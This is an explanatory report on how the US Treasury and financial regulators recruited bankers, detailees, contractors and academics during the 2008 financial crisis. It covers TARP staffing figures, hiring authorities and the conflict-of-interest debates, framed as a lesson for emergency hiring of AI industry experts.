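# Outside experts recruited into the US Treasury and financial regulators during the 2008 crisis, and what their record means for hiring AI industry experts in an emergency

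## The 2008 rescue and the kinds of outsider it drew in

During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US Treasury and financial regulators took on bankers, lawyers, restructuring specialists, economists and whole firms to help rescue the financial system. The main rescue programme was the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), for which Congress authorised $700 billion on 3 October 2008. The Treasury had to create an office to run it, the Office of Financial Stability (OFS), and staff it during the panic. The recruits were controversial from the start because many of the people who understood the failing banks and securities worked, or had recently worked, for firms that stood to gain from the money.

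### From Bear Stearns to the stress tests

Before the crisis, American lenders had made many mortgages to people with poor credit, and banks had bundled home loans into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from homeowners' monthly payments. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, investors could no longer tell what the securities were worth or which firms would fail because of them. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed, and JPMorgan Chase bought it. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson helped organise a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to support the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury's changed man*.

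That month Treasury officials also wrote down the options that later became TARP: buy bad assets from banks, insure those assets, put capital into the banks, or greatly expand federally guaranteed mortgage refinancing. They did not take the list to Congress. Swagel, the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, explains in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that officials saw little prospect of approval until Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, could testify that the crisis had arrived.

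In early September 2008, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that supported much of the mortgage market, under a legal arrangement called conservatorship. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Within days the Federal Reserve had rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG), whose later payments to other financial firms became one of the most disputed parts of the crisis. Shares in a large money market fund, a type of fund that savers treat almost like cash, fell below their promised value of one dollar. Investors fled similar funds, and big industrial companies told the Treasury that they would soon be unable to borrow to meet their daily needs.

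On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. Jester, Nason and Norton, who were at the Treasury during those weeks, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that they had doubted from the beginning that buying assets would be enough and wanted the law to allow other measures.

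The rescue law's main definition of a "troubled asset" covered mortgages and securities based on them, but a second definition covered any financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. As Copeland (2008) explains in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, an analysis written for Congress, the law released the money in stages: $250 billion at once, $350 billion in total if the president certified the need, and the full sum if Congress did not object within 15 days. It placed the Office of Financial Stability (OFS) inside the Treasury's Office of Domestic Finance and allowed Paulson to name an interim head without waiting for the Senate. It also set up a board of agency heads, a Congressional Oversight Panel and a special inspector general to oversee the programme, and it assigned the Government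 Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, to audit it. Much of the evidence about the recruits comes from these overseers.

Within two weeks the Treasury changed its plan because officials concluded that buying assets would be too slow and too small. On 13 October it presented the largest banks with the Capital Purchase Program (CPP), under which the government would buy up to $250 billion of preferred shares. These shares pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote, so the government could put money into a bank without running it. Each bank could sell the Treasury shares worth between 1 and 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. By 25 November the Treasury had put more than $150 billion into 52 institutions, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008). By then it had also dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets on a large scale.

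Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as president on 20 January 2009, and Timothy Geithner, until then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replaced Paulson. Under the new team, regulators ran "stress tests" on the 19 largest banking firms to estimate how much capital each would need in a deeper recession. The government offered capital to any that could not raise it privately. By then TARP was also being used to rescue AIG and two car manufacturers. The skills the Treasury needed had changed from pricing securities in early October to valuing banks two weeks later and reorganising industrial companies by the winter.

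### Who did what, and what the Treasury lacked

Many agencies shared power over American finance. Paulson later complained of a "balkanized, outdated regulatory system" in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington sets monetary policy and supervises the parent companies of banks. *Bankruptcies, Bailouts and the Banking Bureaucracy* (Khademian, 2009) lists the other supervisors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, deals with failed banks and supervises many state-chartered ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and in 2008 a separate office supervised savings institutions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets, chiefly by enforcing disclosure to investors.

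During the crisis, the Federal Reserve lent first to banks and then, under emergency powers, to other firms and markets. The New York Fed, the regional reserve bank closest to Wall Street, did much of this lending. Under one facility, announced in November 2008, it could lend up to $200 billion to holders of securities backed by consumer loans, and TARP would cover up to $20 billion of losses. The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt. The SEC had a smaller part in the rescue, though its chairman sat on the board that oversaw TARP.

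None of them had much of a plan. When Bernanke became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2006 and asked for its handbook on financial crises, the staff gave him about four typewritten pages. Their main advice was to open the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks. He told the story at the Brookings Institution's *Responding to the Global Financial Crisis* (2018). At the same event, the economist Andrew Metrick pointed out that the FDIC could wind up failing banks but not other failing firms, although by 2008 more than half the credit in the economy came from other lenders.

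The Treasury made policy, drafted legislation, convened the regulators and tried to persuade financial firms to act, but before October 2008 it had neither the authority nor the money to deal with those firms as an investor would. In 2007, for example, Paulson urged Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to pool upward of $75 billion in a fund that would buy assets from troubled investment vehicles, but the banks could not agree on prices and the plan failed. Treasury economists did study the housing market. Swagel describes a statistical model that related foreclosures to unemployment, house prices and past foreclosure rates, for the nation and for the worst-affected states. A secretary can use such a model to judge how bad a recession may get, but a buyer can't use it to decide what to pay for a particular bundle of mortgages, and there were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities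 that the Treasury might have bought. Even the prevention of foreclosures had "never been a Treasury issue", one official told PBS, the public broadcaster, because it belonged to the bank regulators and the housing department.

The shortage of deal-makers thus follows from the division of work, and the Treasury's own planning assumed it. The emergency memo that Paulson's staff prepared in early 2008 expected private asset managers to manage any securities the government bought. Top officials knew the markets, since Paulson had been chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, but the department lacked a staff beneath them to do the work. Regulators could supply some of that staff work. Under the CPP, a bank applied to its own supervisor, which reviewed the application and sent the Treasury a recommendation. The Treasury gave that advice "considerable weight" before deciding, as Kashkari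 (2008) told senators in *Interim Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability Neel Kashkari Testimony Before the Senate*. No other agency had a ready-made process that the Treasury could borrow for auctions of securities or negotiations with a single large, failing firm.

### Six ways in

People who speak of "outsiders" in the 2008 rescue often run together several groups who entered government by different routes and on different terms.

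A political appointee serves at the choice of the president or of a department's leadership and usually leaves when the administration does. The best-known case is Neel Kashkari, whom Paulson put in charge of TARP on 6 October 2008. He had been a vice president at Goldman Sachs, and much of the press coverage mentioned little else about his background. According to the Treasury Department's *Kashkari Appointed Interim Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability*, he had worked at the Treasury since July 2006, partly on its response to the housing crisis, and as a banker had specialised in advising computer security companies. He therefore knew the department well when he took over TARP, but he had not been a mortgage trader at Goldman. He stayed on after the administration that appointed him left, running the programme until May 2009, according to Esmen (2021), in *Lessons Learned*.

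Dan Jester held no office in the Treasury but was working for it as a contractor when he helped to design the CPP with David Nason, an assistant secretary, and Jeremiah Norton, a deputy assistant secretary. The three later wrote a history of the programme together and describe making its main choices jointly, so a contractor could evidently be closely involved in major decisions.

By GAO's count, OFS had made only five permanent hires by 21 November 2008. The Treasury was trying to fill the senior career posts first, so that somebody who knew the programme would still be there after January. Career hires are permanent civil servants, who keep their posts when the presidency changes hands.

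A detailee is a government employee whom one office or agency lends to another for a limited time. James Lambright is a nearly pure example. He headed the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, when the Treasury made him TARP's interim chief investment officer in October 2008, and he kept his job at the bank while he served, as the bank announced in *Lambright Named Treasury's Chief Investment Officer for Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008).

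Academic economists took part both inside and outside government. Bernanke, who had studied the Great Depression as an academic, ran the central bank. Others gave advice while staying at their universities. Alan Blinder of Princeton, for instance, was never on TARP's staff but was one of four professors who assessed the programme for the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Assessing the TARP on the Eve of Its Expiration* (2010).

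Finally, the Treasury could hire a firm. It appointed Bank of New York Mellon as a financial agent to keep custody of TARP's assets. A financial agent acts for the Treasury outside ordinary procurement rules and owes it a duty of loyalty. For legal and accounting work, the Treasury mostly used ordinary government contracts.

The detailees were new to OFS but not to government, which fits badly with the popular picture of a Wall Street takeover. GAO reported that the office's five interim chiefs came from the OCC, the Federal Reserve, a Treasury fund for community lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Monetary Fund. None came directly from a private-sector bank. Kashkari told senators that he was drawing on veterans "from across the government" to launch the programme while the Treasury looked for permanent staff.

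A person's last employer can also mislead in the other direction. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Names Interim Chief Investment Officer for TARP* notes that Lambright had come to the Export-Import Bank in 2001 from Credit Suisse First Boston, where he worked in private equity. His last job makes him a public official, but he can be called a banker based on his whole career. The takeover story is wrong about where OFS found its first managers. It fits the very top of the Treasury better, since Paulson had spent his career on Wall Street.

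### Conflicts of interest, the revolving door and capture

Critics of the recruits made three charges, which need different evidence. A conflict of interest exists when an official's private interest could affect, or appear to affect, an official decision, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Hired firms can have conflicts too. Bank of New York Mellon became TARP's custodian on 14 October 2008, the same day that the Treasury announced it as one of the first nine banks to join the CPP. Kashkari told the Senate that such overlaps were hard to avoid because the firms with the relevant expertise might own assets that TARP could buy, or have clients who did.

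The revolving door is the movement of people between regulators and the industry they regulate. It runs both ways, so a complete record has to include where recruits came from and where they went afterwards. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. It can result from money, the hope of a future job, dependence on the industry for information, or a shared outlook, which is the hardest cause to prove. One critic told PBS that Paulson had trouble breaking away from his "cultural identity" with financiers and trusted them more than they deserved. Swagel, who worked for Paulson, calls it "too easy—and wrong" to think that the secretary was looking after Wall Street, and says that the switch to buying bank shares was a response to the markets. He also admits that his account will look defensive. Neither man's impression can settle the matter,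 so the decisions themselves have to be examined.

Recruitment of this kind had to meet several criteria to work, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. The recruits had to arrive in time, and the Treasury went from the passage of the law to a plan to buy bank shares in ten days, far less time than a normal federal hiring process takes. They had to know how to do the job, which changed within two weeks. They also had to decide impartially, others had to be able to check that they had, and the public had to believe it.

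The last question matters for more than reputation, because by 2010 the Congressional Oversight Panel thought that TARP's most serious consequence might be a government less able to respond to the next crisis, since voters would not accept another such programme. The panel traced the anger mainly to other causes, including poor explanations, missing data on what banks did with the money, and the hardship of millions of people whom the rescue had not reached. It is difficult to say how much the recruits' backgrounds added to the anger, but Swagel thought suspicion of Paulson's motives was already having an effect in the autumn of 2008, when journalists refused to believe explanations that Swagel insists were true.

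## Finding and appointing Treasury staff within weeks

The Treasury looked for crisis staff in two ways. Paulson brought in people he knew, several of them former colleagues at Goldman Sachs, as advisers and contractors without a formal competition. He recruited a handful of people this way, and they had a great deal of influence. The department's personnel staff meanwhile used special hiring powers in the rescue law, borrowed employees from other agencies and read emailed résumés. They eventually filled a whole office, but most of the money had left the Treasury before most of the permanent employees arrived.

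### Paulson's former colleagues

Kashkari had been at the Treasury the longest. He started as Paulson's senior adviser, and his early work included an energy-security plan and American engagement with India. By October 2008 he was assistant secretary for international economics. The Treasury Department said he kept that title when Paulson put him in charge of TARP, while a colleague took over its duties. Paulson could fill the TARP post three days after the law passed partly because Kashkari already worked for him. Kashkari's background did not make him an obvious choice, since he had trained as an engineer and developed technology for space-science missions before becoming a banker, but Paulson had watched him work for two years.

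Kendrick Wilson headed the group at Goldman that advised banks and other financial firms. In August 2008 he agreed to work for Paulson, without pay, until Bush's term ended the following January. The two men had met at Dartmouth College, whose student newspaper, The Dartmouth, reported in *Wilson '69 takes U.S. Treasury post* (2008) that Paulson had helped bring Wilson to Goldman and that they went fishing together every year. Bush himself telephoned to offer the job, and Wilson told him that he was interested but had not fully thought it through.

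Wilson was formally a short-term contractor, hired to analyse financial markets for Paulson. He had useful experience from advising troubled lenders such as Wachovia and National City. A Treasury spokeswoman told The Dartmouth that the department had considered "a broad range of people" before picking him. Outsiders have little to check this claim against, because the Treasury did not have to rank candidates for this kind of post as it would for an ordinary civil service job.

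Dan Jester, who helped to design the CPP, had been Goldman's deputy chief financial officer until 2005. By September 2008 he was a contractor at the Treasury and its main representative in the rescue of AIG, and for a while he worked from the insurer's offices. He was paid $30,000 for six months, according to ProPublica's *Treasury's 'Point Man' on AIG Bailout That Benefited Goldman, Owned Goldman Stock*. During two months that autumn Geithner, then at the New York Fed, spoke to him by phone 103 times, more often than to anyone except Paulson. As a contractor, Jester was not covered by the conflict-of-interest rules for employees, and he reportedly still owned Goldman shares.

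Edward Forst had run Goldman's asset management business and was helping to manage Harvard University's endowment when the crisis came. He helped set up OFS, and CBS News lists him as an adviser to Paulson in 2008. Steve Shafran, another former Goldman banker, advised Paulson on student loans and the government's guarantee for money market funds.

These Goldman alumni had followed different careers. Wilson came straight from the bank, but Jester had left three years earlier, Forst had moved to a university, and Kashkari was already a government official. As Goldman's former chief executive, Paulson could judge all of them from his own experience or that of people he trusted. This knowledge replaced the examination or interviews used in ordinary hiring. Paulson could also rely on it before October, while the Treasury still had no special hiring powers. Wilson started work before the government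 took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and at least a month before Paulson asked Congress for the $700 billion.

### What the official routes allowed the Treasury to skip

Federal agencies normally fill a job by publishing the vacancy, formally rating and ranking the applicants, and having a manager choose from near the top of the list. This protects applicants against favouritism, but it is slow and works best when the agency knows exactly what the job will be.

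Section 101(c) of the rescue law gave the Treasury direct-hire authority for TARP. According to GAO, the Treasury still had to announce every job it filled this way, but it could interview and appoint people without formally rating and ranking them. It used this authority in coordination with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring.

The Treasury also used Schedule A, an older exception for jobs that an agency cannot practically fill by examination. OPM gave the department a specific Schedule A authority for posts that needed unique or highly specialised qualifications. The exception does not cover policy-making jobs or the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top civil servants. To bring specialists into senior jobs in a temporary programme, the Treasury could make limited-term executive appointments, which last up to three years and do not require the competition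 that a permanent executive post does. People already in government could move to OFS by promotion or reassignment.

Borrowing detailees from other agencies avoided recruitment altogether. They were already on the federal payroll, had usually filed any required financial disclosure with their home agencies, and could return when the work ended. The Treasury reimbursed those agencies. In January 2009 it had agreements with the SEC, the housing department and the supervisor of savings institutions to borrow four employees for periods of 30 days to two years. Officials told GAO that detailees suited OFS because TARP was not a permanent function of the Treasury and its activities were still changing. But the lending agency loses a worker, often one with scarce skills, and financial regulators have their own emergencies to handle in a financial crisis.

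The Treasury asked outside candidates interested in TARP to send a résumé to a special email address, without waiting for a vacancy to appear on OPM's website. It later set up separate mailboxes for fields such as compliance, risk management and economic analysis, and asked people to choose the one that best matched their experience. It could then appoint candidates by direct hire or under Schedule A. The mailboxes let the Treasury collect candidates before it had finished describing the jobs, but many applicants were not qualified, and staff had to read every résumé. In January 2009, information technology staff were working on a way to sort the résumés automatically.

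These powers let the Treasury select candidates faster, but selection was only one of the slow steps. New employees still had to disclose their finances, and the Treasury still could not pay as much as rival employers could.

### Borrowed managers

Treasury officials told GAO that they looked inside government for the first managers of OFS because the programme had to begin as soon as Congress passed the law. They wanted people with the right skills to lead temporarily and build a structure for others to run. On 13 October Kashkari announced the five interim chiefs, whose backgrounds Cacas (2008) reported for Federal News Radio. Tom Bloom of the OCC became chief financial officer, and Jonathan Fiechter of the International Monetary Fund took charge of risk. Donna Gambrell, who directed the Treasury's Community Development Financial Institutions (CDFI) Fund for community lenders, led the work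 on keeping people in their homes. The compliance chief came from the Federal Reserve.

The fifth post, chief investment officer, changed hands almost at once. The original choice was Reuben Jeffery, then a senior State Department official, but Lambright replaced him on 22 October. Lists of the five recruits therefore disagree: the Washington Times (2008) reported that one came from the State Department, whereas GAO's later list has the Export-Import Bank instead. Jeffery had spent 18 years on Wall Street and was a Goldman alumnus, as the journalist and critic Klein (2008) pointed out in *The Bailout Profiteers*. The search inside government had thus also led to a former Goldman banker to invest the money, though he did not stay long enough to affect the programme much.

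The temporary managers also had to hand over during a change of president. By mid-January 2009 the Treasury had appointed a permanent chief financial officer, and a deputy on loan from the Bureau of the Public Debt was standing in as head of compliance. The interim risk chief was likely to leave before the Treasury found a successor, because it wanted someone with both public and private experience and expected the search to take time. Obama's transition team asked Kashkari to stay until his successor was in place, and Lambright to stay for up to two more months. The manager of the CPP overlapped briefly with a permanent replacement, who arrived in early January. These arrangements kept TARP running through the handover, but they depended on people with other jobs being willing to stay.

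### From 48 staff to 166

GAO counted the office's employees every two or three months, using Treasury data. The totals leave out contractors and the many Treasury employees who spent part of their time on TARP.

| Date | Permanent staff | Detailees | Total | Treasury's estimate of full staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | 5 | 43 | 48 | about 130 |
| 26 January 2009 | 38 | 52 | 90 | about 131 |
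| 16 March 2009 | 77 | 36 | 113 | 196 |
| 8 June 2009 | 137 | 29 | 166 | 225 for fiscal year 2010 |

In November, nine out of ten people in the office were on loan. The share fell to 58 percent by January and about 17 percent by June. The 137 people counted as permanent staff include some on limited-term appointments.

The Treasury had hoped to fill the roughly 130 posts by the end of December 2008. At the end of January it was still 41 people short. Over the next seven weeks it added 23 staff, but the new administration was starting new programmes, so the Treasury's estimate of the staff it needed rose by 65 and the shortfall doubled to 83. By June, eight months after Congress created the office, the shortfall had fallen to 59.

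The Treasury paid out TARP money much faster than it hired permanent staff. According to GAO, it had paid out $293.7 billion across all its TARP programmes by 23 January and $330 billion by 12 June. Almost nine-tenths of the June total had therefore gone out by late January, when little more than a quarter of June's permanent staff were in place. The Treasury could do this because the bank supervisors reviewed applications, detailees helped to process them and hired firms did much of the legal and financial work. Direct-hire authority contributed little to the first payments, but it was useful for finding people to manage the investments afterwards.

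Even in June, the Treasury was much closer to fully staffing the part of the office that made investments than the parts that checked compliance and tried to prevent foreclosures. The chief investment officer had 57 people and eight vacancies. The risk and compliance office had 20 people and 16 vacancies, and the homeownership office had nine people and 16 vacancies. New policies may explain part of the difference, since the large programme to modify mortgages dated only from the spring.

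GAO also reported that 50 of the 77 permanent employees in March had come from elsewhere in the Treasury or the federal government, and 27 from the private sector. With the 36 detailees included, people hired from the private sector made up about a quarter of the office. The count is by most recent job, and "private sector" covers more than Wall Street, but the pattern among the interim chiefs evidently held for the wider office.

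The Federal Reserve Board lent ten of the 36 detailees, more than any other body. The Internal Revenue Service lent four, the SEC and the housing department three each, and the alcohol and tobacco tax bureau one. GAO reported that 12 detailees had become permanent staff by 20 March. The loans had let the Treasury see their work, and let them find out what the job was like, before either side had to commit.

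### Why hiring remained slow

The Treasury had plenty of applicants. Government Executive's *Treasury increases bailout staffing, but still faces hurdles* referred to a flood of applications and repeated GAO's finding that the main difficulties were financial disclosure and pay.

Senior recruits, and nearly everyone else except administrative support staff, had to complete a form listing their financial interests. Ethics officials then checked for conflicts with the work. Bank shares cause little trouble at most agencies, but OFS was putting money into hundreds of banks and might support the market for almost any mortgage security. Some qualified candidates dropped out when they learned that their investments were a problem. The reviews could also substantially delay a hire that had otherwise skipped the usual procedures.

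The department responded by asking about conflicts of interest early in recruitment. In February 2009 it also adopted a procedure for candidates to submit their confidential disclosure reports for a first review before their appointment. In the following weeks it received 28 of 31 reports in advance. According to GAO, permanent employees who filed such reports did so an average of about 21 days before their appointment. Applicants could thus learn that a shareholding posed a conflict before resigning from another job, and the Treasury could avoid spending weeks on somebody who would refuse to sell.

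Pay was harder to fix. The people best suited to OFS often worked for financial regulators, which can set salaries outside the pay system that binds the Treasury. The department offered some recruits promotions or the highest rate the rules allowed, which helped with junior and mid-level staff but did not always close the pay gap for senior executives. It could pay recruitment bonuses only to people who were not already federal employees, so it could not use them to attract the regulators' bank examiners. Relocation bonuses did not help much because most of the regulators' staff would not have had to move.

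The pay problem hardly arose for Paulson's own recruits. Wilson worked for nothing and Jester for the equivalent of $60,000 a year. A former investment banker may be able to afford that for a few months, but a civil servant with a mortgage may not be able to take a pay cut. The Treasury's pay limits therefore made it easier to get short-term help from rich people than from experienced regulators. Such limits can make emergency hiring favor the rich even if nobody intends it.

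GAO noted in March 2009 that Treasury officials had not documented why candidates turned down jobs. The officials believed that pay and conflicts of interest were still the main obstacles. The evidence establishes that these obstacles were real, but not how many candidates each one deterred or whether those candidates were better than the people who joined.

The changing purpose of TARP caused another delay. On 13 October Kashkari described seven policy teams, including one to buy mortgages and another to buy mortgage-backed securities. A month later Paulson announced that the Treasury would not make those purchases. At the end of October the department had hired a human resources contractor, whose main job became writing job descriptions for OFS. The contractor had to discard some earlier drafts because the posts no longer made sense. By 26 January it had finished 28 descriptions for an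 office that was meant to have about 131 people.

GAO repeatedly pressed the Treasury for a formal workforce plan that would estimate the skills it needed and set out how to divide the work between temporary and permanent staff. In the first months the department had little more than needs assessments from the interim chiefs, an organisation chart and a growing set of job descriptions. GAO accepted that long-term planning was difficult while the programme kept changing. By March the Treasury had a draft plan, and by June GAO found a more structured hiring process, with regular vacancy notices and standard ways of reviewing candidates. Officials said early hiring had been informal because they needed people to start quickly.

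The Treasury probably could not have written a reliable plan in October 2008, because it did not know which assets it would buy. But it could have decided earlier which skills it would need under any version of the programme, such as accounting, compliance and contract management. The auditors had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Richard Hillman of GAO told a House subcommittee in March 2009 that his agency was hiring for specific posts, bringing back retired staff and seeking outside experts in financial markets to keep up with TARP (Government Executive, *TARP staffing continues to increase*).

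### Geithner's counsellors and the auto team

The change of administration opened many of the political posts above OFS. To fill one, a president has to choose a candidate, wait for checks on their finances and taxes, send a nomination to the Senate and win a vote. In March 2009 two candidates for deputy secretary, the Treasury's second-highest post, withdrew before Obama had nominated them. They were Annette Nazareth, a former SEC commissioner, and H. Rodgin Cohen, a lawyer who had advised many of the largest banks. The Senate confirmed Neal Wolin as deputy secretary in May. In mid-June Kashkari's successor was still awaiting confirmation, an acting official was in charge of TARP's investments, and the homeownership office had an interim chief.

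Geithner got around the delay by relying on counsellors, advisers who do not need Senate confirmation. The most important was Lee Sachs, who had spent more than a decade at Bear Stearns before joining the Treasury in 1998, under President Clinton. *Sachs Appeal*, a New Republic profile from the summer of 2009, reports that he and Geithner became friends there. Sachs was among the first economic officials to arrive at Obama's transition headquarters, where a colleague found the financial crisis team "shockingly skeletal". He went back and forth between the Federal Reserve, the outgoing Treasury team and the bank supervisors to find out how bad things were. When Obama chose Geithner in late November, Geithner put Sachs in charge of the crisis response.

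Many people expected Sachs to become under secretary for domestic finance, the official to whom the head of OFS reports, but in March 2009 news came that he would remain a counsellor. A Treasury spokesman said that Sachs had no problem with his vetting and had declined the higher post for personal reasons. He therefore had no confirmation hearing and did not report regularly to Congress. He still worked on the plan for buying troubled assets with private investors, and he accompanied Geithner to the March meeting where Obama's advisers debated whether to take over large banks. By July he had about half a dozen aides, mostly from Wall Street, and they were deeply involved in the decision to refuse more aid to CIT, a failing lender.

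Sachs, like Jester, had far more influence than his title implied. But the department already knew Sachs from his three years of earlier public service, and his appointment was more than a stopgap for a few weeks. He had been working on the crisis for eight months when the magazine described him as Geithner's senior financial official in all but name, and he expected to stay.

The administration used advisers in the same way for the car industry. Its auto task force was formally a committee of cabinet members and senior aides, led by Geithner and Lawrence Summers, the director of Obama's National Economic Council. A small team at the Treasury did the detailed work on General Motors and Chrysler. In February 2009 the administration chose Steven Rattner, a private equity investor and Democratic fundraiser, to lead that team. Ron Bloom, a former investment banker who had gone to work for the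 steelworkers' union, joined him as a senior adviser. Bloom had negotiated for workers in earlier restructurings, experience that Paulson's circle of bankers had lacked. Neither Rattner nor Bloom needed a Senate vote, so they could start on the companies' restructuring plans that winter.

### Known people and narrow circles

Paulson's defenders mainly cited the lack of time. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, told The New York Times in October 2008 that in calmer conditions an independent committee would examine each recruit's possible conflicts of interest, but that nobody could impose such a process in an emergency. *Frankly, Goldman, What About the CDOs?* (2008), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes his remarks and criticises the newspaper for treating Goldman too gently. The hiring figures support Langevoort on timing, because Paulson would have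 had only five permanent employees by late November if he had waited for them to arrive through the official routes.

That argument explains why Paulson did without a vetting committee, but not why so many of his advisers had worked at the same bank. He could have called retired regulators, bankruptcy lawyers or bankers from other firms just as quickly. He most likely chose people he had worked with because he could vouch for them, and an incompetent adviser in September 2008 might have done great damage before anyone noticed. But a recommendation from a trusted colleague elsewhere might have worked almost as well, and would have brought in people with different loyalties and habits of thought.

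The critics could make their case without alleging a conspiracy. As CJR argued, the advisers' decisions directly affected Goldman, where they still had friends and might one day work again, and selling their shares did not remove those ties. The column also objected that former executives of Goldman and its rivals now had a large part in deciding what to do about the exotic securities behind the crisis, which those firms had helped to create. A Goldman spokesman answered that alumni in public office hindered the bank more than they helped it in winning business. Goldman had an interest in saying so, and the answer does not address the benefit the critics had in mind, favourable treatment in the rescue.

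The stronger defence of Geithner's team was the Treasury's long-standing shortage of people who knew the markets. The New Republic attributed this partly to the department having a weaker role in regulation than finance ministries abroad, which led people from Wall Street who wanted public service to go elsewhere. The shortage is a good reason to hire someone like Sachs, but it doesn't justify every appointment. The Nation's *Wall Street in Washington*, an opinion piece, attacked Geithner for choosing a Goldman lobbyist, Mark Patterson, as his top aide. Patterson became his chief of staff, and the Treasury didn't need someone who could value securities for that job.

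The urgency defence also weakened with time. In September 2008 Paulson had days to find help and no special hiring powers. By the summer of 2009 the Treasury had used direct hire for eight months and had 137 permanent staff at OFS, but Geithner was still depending on Sachs, a friend without a confirmed post, whose aides came mostly from Wall Street. The magazine described it as an accountability problem that someone in Sachs's position could help design a lucrative programme for money managers without having gone before the Senate. It also reported that career staff had vetted the applicants and made the selections. This was a real safeguard on the choice of firms, but not on the design of the programme.

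Geithner told the magazine that he hoped to leave behind a larger career staff with expertise in markets, regulation and financial law. A later secretary could then still call on friends in a crisis, but would also have people in the department able to question their advice.

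## Recruiting market specialists into the Federal Reserve, SEC and FDIC

The Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC already had permanent staff who understood financial firms, which Geithner hoped the Treasury would have by the time he left. They could also pay more than the Treasury. They mostly used outsiders to fill gaps in their existing organisations, and many of the recruits arrived after the worst of the panic.

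### Pay, staff and time

In 1989, after the savings and loan collapse, Congress freed the FDIC, the OCC and other bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale. They could set their own salaries but had to try to keep them comparable to one another's. The SEC gained a similar power in 2002. The Federal Reserve Board also sets its own pay, and employees of the regional reserve banks are not civil servants, so the New York Fed could hire a senior banker much as a private company would.

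The regulators also had regular work that continued through the crisis. Their examiners were already inside the large banks, with a legal right to see the books, while OFS was still writing job descriptions. An agency in this position has time to decide which skills it is missing, and the SEC took about a year to do so.

Nobody seems to have counted the outsiders at the New York Fed, the SEC or the FDIC the way GAO did for OFS. The evidence is mainly press releases about senior appointments and totals of temporary staff that do not list previous employers. The agencies chose which appointments to announce, so the people described below may not be typical.

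### Bear Stearns' risk officer at the New York Fed

The New York Fed made its most controversial appointment during the panic. On 31 October 2008 it announced that Michael Alix would join its bank supervision group the following Monday as a senior vice president, advising William Rutledge, the head of bank supervision (New York Fed 2008). Alix had been chief risk officer of Bear Stearns from 2006 to 2008, after running the firm's credit risk management for ten years. He had also spent eight years at Merrill Lynch.

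American Banker's *Former Bear Exec Joins New York Fed* called it "an unusual twist" that the Fed had hired the risk chief of a company it had been forced to save. The New York Fed declined to comment. Treasury & Risk's *Keeping Track of Finance Executives* (2008) reported that the appointment had drawn critical coverage and some public outrage by late November.

There was a reasonable case for hiring someone like Alix. In September Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under the Fed's supervision. Their business was much more like Bear's than an ordinary lender's, and few bank examiners were likely to know from the inside how such a firm measured its risks. The New York Fed did not give its reasons, so this rationale is an inference. Alix's title also reveals little about his record, because a chief risk officer may miss a danger or may report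 it correctly and be overruled. Anyone judging the appointment would have needed to know which had happened at Bear, but the announcement did not include this information.

GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) reports that the New York Fed created a risk management division in mid-2009 and that the reserve banks bought much of their specialist help from firms, under 103 contracts worth $659.4 million. But GAO found that neither the New York Fed nor the Board in Washington tracked the total losses the emergency programmes might suffer in a bad economy. The Fed had people who could assess the risk of individual programmes, but it had not assigned anyone to add up those risks.

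### The SEC after Madoff

For nearly two decades, the SEC failed to uncover the investment manager Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, despite numerous warnings. After the scandal, it set out to hire people with current market experience, according to Reuters' *US SEC hires Goldman vice president for enforcement* (2009).

On 16 September 2009, a year after Lehman's bankruptcy, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro named Henry Hu, a law professor at the University of Texas, to lead a new Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation. It was the agency's first new division in 37 years. According to UT Austin News' *Law Professor Henry Hu Named First Director of SEC's New Division* (2009), it combined the existing offices for economic analysis and risk assessment with other functions.

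The next appointments brought in market experience. On 5 November the SEC (2009) announced three senior recruits with backgrounds in risk management, structured finance and corporate transactions. Richard Bookstaber, who became a policy adviser to Hu, had managed risk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, the hedge fund firm Moore Capital and Morgan Stanley. Bruce Kraus, a lawyer from the firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, became Hu's counsel. Willkie's *SEC Announces Bruce Krauss Appointment* (2009) explains that the division was meant to combine economic, financial and legal analysis in one group and to spot developing risks.

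Hu stayed for about 16 months. In November 2010 the SEC announced that he would return to his university in January (*Henry T.C. Hu, Inaugural Director of Division Of Risk, Strategy and Financial*, 2010). A professor on leave can start a division without much suspicion that he is doing favours for a past or future employer on Wall Street. But Hu left while the SEC was busy writing the many new rules required by the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's July 2010 response to the crisis. The announcements describe what the division was supposed to do, so they are poor evidence of whether it noticed risks that the old offices would have missed.

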